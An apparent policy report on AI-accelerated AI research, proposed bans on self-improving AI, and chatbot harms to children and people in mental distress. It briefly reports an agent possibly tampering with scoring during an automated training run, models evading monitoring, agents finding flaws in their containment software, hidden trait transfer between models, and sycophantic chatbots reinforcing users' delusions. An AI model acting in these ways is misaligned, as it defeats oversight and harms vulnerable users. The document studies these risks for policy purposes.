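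More efficient software also means that many experiments need less computing power, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. But ideas that work only in very large models still need very large tests. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far research labour can replace computing power, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, labour could replace computing power quite easily. In their other model, which allowed for experiments growing along with the largest AI models, labour and computing power had to increase together. They couldn't tell from their data which model was right.

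Evidence from Anthropic makes the most pessimistic version of the objection about computing power hard to maintain. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running into a shortage of computing power. He still thinks a shortage could slow progress later, which he always considered the most plausible version of the objection. METR's findings therefore moved him strongly towards expecting full automation soon, but only moderately towards expecting progress to accelerate once automation arrives.

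### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the performance of unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

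The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and that date (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

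*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training does not explain the acceleration. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

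Outsiders can't check the most important parts of this. METR says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks. The public evidence that Anthropic sped up is therefore much stronger than the public evidence about why.

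If METR is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability depends on both training compute and methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they have to improve about two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both experiments and labour. If those matter equally, and experiments don't speed up, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra thinks the figure may be about 10 by now, because the easiest improvements run out sooner at the higher speed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

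Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. But people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools have improved enormously since then, so the trial is weak evidence of their present value, but it is still a good reason not to rely on self-reports.

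Anthropic's own threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" requires, roughly, that overall progress be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI be a plausible cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it has already done so. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by 15 July, but METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

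### Time horizons and pretraining loss

METR published two further sets of results in November, which cover more models but give less evidence about what caused their progress. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold in a year. The best public models reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

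Automated research would need these skills. But time horizons would also grow if people made all the improvements, or if companies trained models on more computers. The rate also hasn't changed much recently, since Newsroom America gives the earlier doubling time as four months.

A more basic measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text after the first phase of training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's internal figures so that developers could start to agree on a common measure of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the results for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code.

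Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After that it fell at a rate of about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Loss can also be converted to perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave a model just as uncertain about what comes next. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before February 2026 and at a rate of about 14% a year afterwards. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

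The timing fits the idea that AI had begun to speed up research, but a more ordinary explanation is that a backlog of human ideas, combined with a delayed increase in computing power, could have produced the same sudden bend in the curve. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. This explanation is unproven, but the loss data alone can't rule it out.

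Loss also leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, as Kaplan (2026) notes alongside Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The sharp change in OpenAI's loss doesn't appear in two broader measures of capability, the ECI and an index called MCI. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that this is because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

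Reinforcement learning could account for some of the recent acceleration. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the ECI, found faster progress on three of the four measures it examined, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately trained models on these subjects, where a computer can easily check the answers. A better training method invented by people would produce the same pattern as AI speeding up research, at least for a while.

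### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, responded to METR's assessment within a week. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is about what METR's figures imply, since 80% of the extra 0.9 is roughly 0.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the project's forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

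All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By their rough definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather employ only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Several methods gave similar dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line pointed to the second half of 2027, and doing the same with Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI already does pointed to late 2027. Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up suggested mid-2028. The runs of the full model that matched the 1.7 figure had a median date of February 2027.

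The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because most of these methods use data from the same company. METR's assessment was also the largest single influence on the authors' views. The update therefore carefully describes what would follow if METR is right, but adds little independent evidence that METR is right. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

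### Why the amount of code is a poor measure

Companies can easily count how much code AI writes. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Claude wrote 80% of Anthropic's code by 2026, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and that code output per person had risen eightfold. But researchers do much besides programming, and the extra code may be less valuable than what they wrote before. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, on standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though far from eight times.

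Code that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use. According to a METR study summarised in the same *Notes*, the people who maintain the software behind SWE-bench would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR's estimate for Anthropic avoids this problem because it is based on the models' capabilities rather than the amount of code.

Even a real acceleration inside AI laboratories might be hard to see from outside. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broader ones the rest of the economy needs. AI could become very good at optimising training programs, and so speed up its own development, while remaining much less useful for work that a computer can't check. Economic statistics and software sales would then give little warning of the acceleration.

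## Should AI systems be barred from improving AI?

Barring AI systems from all programming would take away one of their most useful skills, and people could still use them to improve AI in other ways. The case for limiting the research that developers hand over to their newest models is stronger, because those models can produce work faster than people can check it. American lawmakers proposed several such limits in 2026, but none had become law by early December.

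### From no coding at all to a conditional pause

The broadest proposal is Tegmark's "Don't teach it to code". Models would not learn to program at all, so they couldn't help write a phone app or code for training AI. Developers would have to remove all code from the training text, including code in textbooks, forum posts and scientific papers. No leading developer has adopted the idea.

Letting a model write code but not run it, as GitHub did with Copilot in 2021, restricts the model's access without reducing its ability to code. This protects the computer only if a programmer reads the code before running it. It also makes the model less useful, because it can't test its own work.

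Several groups of scientists have asked for human approval of changes to AI systems. The Asilomar principles, an earlier and milder proposal, came out of a 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute. Principle 22 allows systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number, but they "must be subject to strict safety and control measures".

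In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Beijing went further, writing that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability. In September 2025, more than 200 public figures backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on prohibitions by the end of 2026. One of its suggested prohibitions covers systems capable of "replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". Read literally, that bans a capability, so it would apply even to a model whose developer never gave it the means to change anything.

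None of these texts specifies what a person has to approve. The autoresearch program tried about 700 changes to a small model's training and kept about 20. If each review took five minutes, a person would need about 58 hours to review every attempt but less than two hours to review the 20 changes that were kept. Reviewing only those 20 is practical, but the reviewer could miss that an agent had tampered with the scoring during the run.

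A ban on automated AI research would still allow ordinary programming. *A Narrow Path* (2024), by the campaign group ControlAI, proposes prohibiting AIs that improve other AIs "at machine speed". This wording aims the ban at cycles of improvement too fast for people to follow, though a regulator would have to decide what speed counts as too fast.

The narrowest proposal is a pause that starts only when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Until then, developers could automate as much as they liked.

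### The developers' own thresholds

Twelve companies had published policies on severe risks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Several of these policies set thresholds for AI research ability, but the companies measure this ability differently.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts "fully automated AI R&D" at its highest level, Critical. A model reaches that level if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it cuts the time needed to produce a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI committed to halting further development at that point until it had worked out adequate safeguards.

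The 1.9-fold acceleration that METR found at Anthropic in October is close to the company's own twofold threshold but far below OpenAI's fivefold figure. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also considers speed, but one of its levels depends on whether a model could fully automate the work of any team at Google that improves AI, at a similar cost.

OpenAI has a second set of thresholds in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. The framework names self-improvement as a source of loss of control, but defines its levels by how independently a model can work and how well it can evade monitoring. A model that tripled the speed of research without hiding anything from its developer might not reach the top level.

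A threshold must also trigger a consequence when a system crosses it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes Anthropic's 2023 promise to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. The company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

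On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including Tegmark and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so their complaints probably differed.

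The criticism has some merit, because Anthropic dropped the promise in the same year that it told investors it might soon cross its own threshold. Its argument against pausing alone may still be correct, but that argument does not count against a rule that binds every developer and, if anything, supports one. Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training in the summer. Sanders's office wrote on 3 September that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back up their promises, but this overlooks that suspension and OpenAI's two-week pause.

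### Four test cases

The proposals are easier to compare when applied to particular uses of AI:

- An engineer at an AI company asks a coding assistant to fix a training program, and reviews the fix before using it.
- An agent rewrites its own instructions after each failed task, while the underlying model stays the same.
- A model tunes another model's training by choosing the data and settings and starting new runs.
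- AI systems run a whole laboratory, and choose the research questions as well as doing the experiments.

| Proposal | Coding assistant | Agent editing its instructions | Model tuning another's training | AI-run laboratory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No coding | Bars it | Allows it if the instructions are in plain English | Bars most of it | Bars it |
| Write but not run | Lets it suggest fixes but not test them | Allows it if the instructions are in plain English | Bars it from starting runs | Bars it |
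| Human approval of every change | Allows it | Bars unapproved edits | Bars unapproved changes | Slows it to the speed of the reviewers |
| Ban on automated AI research | Probably allows it | Probably allows it | Depends on the definition | Bars it |
| Pause at a threshold | Allows it below the threshold | Allows it below the threshold | Allows it below the threshold | Bars it if tests detect the ability in time |

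A company may run thousands of coding assistants, each of which looks harmless on its own. A threshold based on the speed of progress would capture their combined effect, which a rule about individual assistants would miss. A ban on AI-run laboratories would miss it too. People were still in charge at Anthropic when METR measured the company's acceleration, so such a ban would have allowed all of it.

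The approval rule is too broad when applied to the agent that edits its instructions. Many assistants save notes for later use. Read literally, the Beijing wording could require a person's approval before an assistant recorded that a user prefers metric units. A sensible law would exempt such changes, but it would then need a way to distinguish them from the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits, which more than doubled its score on a programming test.

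Tuning another model's training is the hardest case to define. Simple programs have searched for good training settings for decades, and nobody considers that research, but a language model that reads the results, invents a new training method and tries it is doing research. Many real systems fall between the two.

### Bills on self-improving AI

The mildest of the federal bills, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would only measure AI self-improvement. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026) covered it at the end of August. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would track how well models do AI research. It could also ask developers how much of that work they complete without human review, according to the Office of Rep. George Whitesides' *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to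 Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The sponsors were responding to *Pacing the Frontier*, a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI development.

Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively self-improve or that alter their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that the ban would last until federal safeguards existed and an agency approved the activity. Employees who disabled containment systems would face criminal penalties. Khanna had shared only a summary of the bill when he announced it in September.

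*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the same month, targets superintelligence itself more than the methods used to build it. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Offenders could face 20 years in prison. Its definition of superintelligence includes systems that match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which might already cover some models on sale. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that the bill's support was unclear. Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that a bill in the United Kingdom also seeks a ban.

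By December the serious federal proposals had become more detailed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that would create a new regulator with power to block dangerous models. Only one, the SAFE AI Act, directly addresses self-improvement. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, released it for comment as a discussion draft in early December. Under the draft, CAISI could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

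Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not start until July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The power to order an emergency halt would begin almost immediately, but a regulator would have to recognise the emergency before using it.

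California could act sooner. On 7 December Josh Becker, a state senator, introduced SB 27, which would apply from April 2027 to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI research and have trained at least one very large model. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits in the bill. A developer could use only a set share of its computing power for research. It also could not use a model to automate frontier research until a set period had passed since the model last changed, though during that period it could still train the model, test it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security.

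The limit on computing power would have to be severe to cancel the recent acceleration. If experiments and labour contribute equally to research, halving computing power slows research by only about 29%, and offsetting a doubling in speed would require cutting computing power to a quarter. As for the delay, a hypothetical three-month wait would make little difference while each generation of models took a year, but it would become the main limit on the loop if generations began to arrive every few weeks.

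Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 and advised one of its co-sponsors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, also endorses it, but would not have endorsed such a bill a year earlier because he feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He also mentions SB 11, a bill from the same day that would impose an outright moratorium. SB 11 appears to be part of the package described in KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026), which includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI.

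### A halt that covers human researchers

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, think banning AI from doing AI research would not be enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop people from advancing general AI as well. The agreement would prohibit new training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. People could keep using the publicly available models that already exceed the upper limit.

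The research ban is meant to keep these limits effective. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level every year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and could escape monitoring altogether. A single invention can also bring a sudden jump. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of progress. They therefore conclude that counting chips cannot hold AI at a fixed level while research continues.

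The halt could last decades. They suggest three possible conditions for lifting it: a years-long record of solving alignment problems, a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist.

### Why supporters want a ban

One reason to bar AI systems from improving AI is that people can't review research as fast as AI can do it. If each employee's output of code rises eightfold, as it has at Anthropic, and the same employees do the reviewing, a change that used to get 40 minutes of attention gets five. In practice AI will have to take over the reviewing too, but two copies of one model are likely to overlook the same mistakes.

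Mistakes can also pass from one model to the next. Whitesides argues that when machines train machines, "small glitches can snowball into major security risks fast". A 2025 experiment by Alex Cloud and colleagues supports part of this. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write only sequences of numbers. A second copy of the original model, trained on those numbers, began to name owls as its favourite animal far more often, although nothing in the numbers referred to owls. The effect largely disappeared when the two models were built from different base models. AI companies often build new models from their predecessors, so this limit may not protect them much.

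Suppose each generation of an AI system had a 98% chance of keeping some essential trait, such as honesty with its operators. The chance that the trait survived 20 generations would be about 67%. The true figure might be much higher, because developers test each generation and could repair the fault. It would be lower if a faulty model helped design the tests.

The loop may also be hard to stop once it is running. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to act before anyone trains a model that can automate AI research. Until then, controlling large training runs is enough. Afterwards, governments would also have to control how people use the finished model, because it could find methods that need fewer chips. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers to keep the ability to slow or shut down their models, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan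 AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). People would still have the methods a model had discovered before it was shut down.

### Objections and replies

A model that can't program may also reason less well. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), researchers at the AI company Cohere trained models with and without programs in the training text. Including programs improved scores on ordinary-language reasoning by up to 8.2%. This is a good argument against Tegmark's rule, though leaving programs out did less harm than people often suppose, and the models were small by current standards. The argument doesn't apply to a ban on automated research, which would let models keep the skill and restrict how developers use it.

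Opponents can also point out that AI already writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so a ban would disrupt almost everything they do. METR's estimates suggest how much a ban would slow progress. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one, nearly 40% slower than now. The loss could be greater at first, because engineers have reorganised their work around AI. SB 27 would reduce the disruption by letting them keep using older models.

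The objection about security and safety research is harder to answer. OpenAI's agents found flaws in the software meant to contain them, and the company used the results to repair it. Developers will also want AI's help with alignment, since people may not solve it fast enough alone. An exemption like the one in SB 27 covers the clear cases, but the same work often makes AI both safer and more capable. Training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research, and it also turned language models into products that millions of people wanted. A company that wanted to avoid a ban could describe much of its ordinary research as safety work.

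Scher and colleagues doubt that automated alignment research would justify continuing AI development. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They grant that the plan might work if developers were much more cautious than they are now. Their doubts apply most to handing the whole problem to AI. Using a model to find a bug in a monitoring program doesn't carry the same risk, and a ban that treated the two alike would make laboratories less safe.

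The last objection is that nobody could check whether companies complied. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips in buildings that inspectors can find. But a model doing research uses the same chips in much the same way as a model answering customers' questions, so inspectors would struggle to tell the two apart. They would find it even harder to tell whether an engineer thought of an experiment or approved one that an AI had proposed.

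Khanna would put independent auditors inside every frontier laboratory, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators there. Scher and colleagues would add interviews and whistleblower protections, and think this manageable because perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would become less manageable as AI supplied those skills instead. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can measure how much a company relies on AI, at least when the company cooperates.

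Some rules are much easier to check than others. An auditor can compare the date a model last changed with the date researchers began using it, or add up the computing power assigned to research. A requirement for "meaningful human oversight" is harder to check because it depends on what the reviewer was thinking, and a company could comply on paper by having someone click "approve" a thousand times a day.

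## What harm do chatbots do to children and people in mental distress?

Doctors have recorded dozens of patients whose delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders seemed to get worse as they used a chatbot, and families have sued over the deaths of teenagers. Nobody has measured how often chatbots cause such harm. The evidence on distressed adults includes medical records and a few trials, some of which found that chatbots helped, while the evidence on children consists mostly of surveys and lawsuits. Many children confide in chatbots, but researchers know little about how this affects them.

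### How a conversation can do harm

Sycophancy is the most widely discussed cause of these harms. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to like replies that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time, because it flattered users too much. The company said it had focused too much on users' immediate reactions.

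For most people flattery is a nuisance, but it can strengthen a delusion:

1. A user mentions a suspicion that strangers are sending him coded messages.
2. The chatbot treats this as plausible and adds an explanation, which may be invented.
3. The user takes the explanation as confirmation and returns with a stronger claim.
4. The model bases its next reply on a conversation that already treats the belief as true.

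Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues propose in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (2026) that delusions develop when a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and invented facts. This risk mainly concerns adults with psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality, or mania, which is abnormally high energy that often brings grandiose ideas. Both usually begin in the late teens or later. A chatbot's agreement can also deepen despair at any age, because a person who writes that nobody would miss them needs a reply that disputes it.

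Attachment to a chatbot could harm lonely adults and children in different ways. An adult may gradually give up human company for a chatbot that is always available. A child is still learning how friendship works, and gets little practice from a chatbot that never gets bored or needs anything in return. This idea is plausible but has been studied little. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) collected 119 articles, 32 of which discussed the possible harms in general terms. Only one of those 32 argued that heavy use might impair children's social and emotional development.

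Long conversations can also weaken a chatbot's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when somebody first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks OpenAI's rules after many more messages. A model processes the whole conversation each time it replies, so a long history can outweigh what it learned from shorter examples in training. Heavy users, whether adults or children, are the most exposed.

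The user may change too. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes a minority of users who drift into delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also describes others who sleep badly or withdraw from people, even though no single chatbot reply looks unsafe.

In a crisis, a chatbot may give dangerous information, miss a hint, or repeat a helpline number when the person needs to keep talking. A therapist can phone a relative or arrange emergency care, but most chatbots can't. These problems affect both suicidal adults and children, but a child usually has a responsible adult nearby who may not know about the conversation.

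### A trial with 981 adults

The largest experiment on these effects recruited adults from the general public, not people in distress. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people, aged 40 on average, to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Each person was randomly assigned to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they chose.

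These differences had little effect. After adjusting for time spent using the chatbot, people who used either voice ended up less lonely than those who typed, but only by 0.03 or 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. People who had personal conversations ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who could choose any topic, though also slightly less dependent on the chatbot.

Over the four weeks of Fang and colleagues' trial, participants on average became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could have caused both changes.

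Participants who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and spending less time with other people at the end of the study, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to talk, and somebody having a bad month might well feel lonelier and talk more.

Participants in the trial spent an average of only 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and the heaviest user spent about 28. This is fairly good evidence that a few minutes a day does most adults little harm over a month, but it can't show what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot through the night while becoming manic.

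### What medical records show

Two large studies searched psychiatric records for such cases. In Denmark, researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients with mental illness for words such as "chatbot". Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients, most commonly through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that the search found notes on 126 patients, and that 11 of the 38 had worsening delusions.

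Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 in the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened with chatbot use.

That is about 1 in 7,700 patients, compared with 1 in 1,400 in Denmark. Much of the gap is because the Danish researchers also counted other kinds of harm. The Danish rate for worsening delusions alone (11 cases) is about 1 in 4,900.

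Both studies probably missed many cases, because they could count a case only if a doctor asked about chatbots and wrote down the answer. They may also have included some false cases, since doctors' notes usually rely on what the patient or family says and not on the chatbot conversation. The Danish researchers stress that they have not shown that chatbots caused the harm, and the Vanderbilt study can't show this either.

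Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the part that the chatbot seemed to play:

- In 18 cases it amplified symptoms that the patient already had.
- In 6 it became the subject of the delusion.
- In 3 it seemed to set off new symptoms in somebody previously healthy.
- One case fitted none of the categories.

Seventeen of the 28 patients were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots for ordinary things such as recipes. But 24 of the 28 had received outpatient treatment before, so most already had mental health problems. The most likely explanation is that chatbots more often worsen a developing illness than create one. Doctors may also ask more questions when a patient first becomes psychotic, which would make them more likely to notice chatbot use.

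Staff documented 24 of the 28 interactions after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing fits the suspicion that this model's sycophancy was especially harmful, but by then many more people were using chatbots and doctors had begun to hear about the problem.

Case reports provide details that the record searches lack. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old man who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. Six weeks into treatment he had improved little and was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient whose doctors considered the chatbot one of several influences and not the primary cause. Both patients' illnesses could have other causes. As *The Parallel Consultation* points out, such reports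 can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do.

### Simulated crises

Researchers can test how chatbots respond in these conversations without putting anyone at risk. In 2025 Ryan McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, repeating each question 100 times with each chatbot. Clinicians had rated how dangerous a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude answered the safest questions and never directly answered the most dangerous ones, but they handled the questions in between inconsistently. Those intermediate questions matter because people in crisis don't always ask for something obviously dangerous.

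OpenAI's own tests show large improvements. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that, in more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. In conversations that suggested psychosis, mania or similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in long conversations, including some chosen because earlier models were likely to fail in them.

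The standards are open to dispute. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies were desirable, the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore means that the model usually meets OpenAI's standards, which any given psychiatrist might not fully share.

In independent simulations cited by Bergson and colleagues, models also differed: GPT-4o performed particularly badly in extended conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge a delusion. Many of the patients in the record studies used older models, so current ones could be less harmful.

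Tests focus on hard cases by design, so they can't show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use. *Beyond Simulations* compared Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, with three GPT models, then examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash. Failures were much more common in the tests than in the real conversations.

### How many ChatGPT users are in distress?

In October 2025 OpenAI published the best-known estimates of how many of its users are in trouble. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, which gives the following numbers of people:

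| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people appear in more than one row, and the figures don't separate teenagers from adults. Researchers were still using them in October 2026, when Bergson and colleagues compared their own results with them.

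The numbers don't show that ChatGPT made anybody ill. In a 2023 government survey, about 1.4% of American adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If ChatGPT's users were similar, and each person with a plan mentioned it to the chatbot in five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15% of users would do so in any given week. That would match OpenAI's figure even if ChatGPT had made nobody suicidal.

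OpenAI also warns that its detection system flags some people wrongly. In a made-up example, 1,000 of every million users are in crisis, and a system detects 900 of them but wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It would flag 999 people who are not in crisis, so more than half of its alarms would be false. It would also miss 100 people in crisis, perhaps because they only hinted at their intentions.

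To estimate harm, researchers would need to know how many of these people got a bad reply. OpenAI says its update cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65% in real use, but doesn't give the rate it started from. Such replies would still reach 12,000 people a week if 1 in 100 of the 1.2 million received one, but 120 if the rate were 1 in 10,000.

Bergson and colleagues found that doctors had recorded a harmful interaction with a chatbot for 0.013% of Vanderbilt patients at some time over more than three years. They write that this rate "converges" with OpenAI's figures on psychosis and mania, but the figures measure different things. OpenAI's are the shares of users and messages that show possible symptoms, whatever the cause, so the similarity could be a coincidence.

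### Children and teenagers

Children use chatbots widely, often before the usual minimum age of 13. *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (Common Sense Media, 2026) surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Two-thirds had used a chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. About a third of all the children surveyed (37% of those who used any kind of AI) had discussed their feelings or personal problems with AI. A quarter of this group sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people do.

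Other surveys give very different figures because they ask different questions:

- Pew Research Center found in autumn 2025 that 12% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice.
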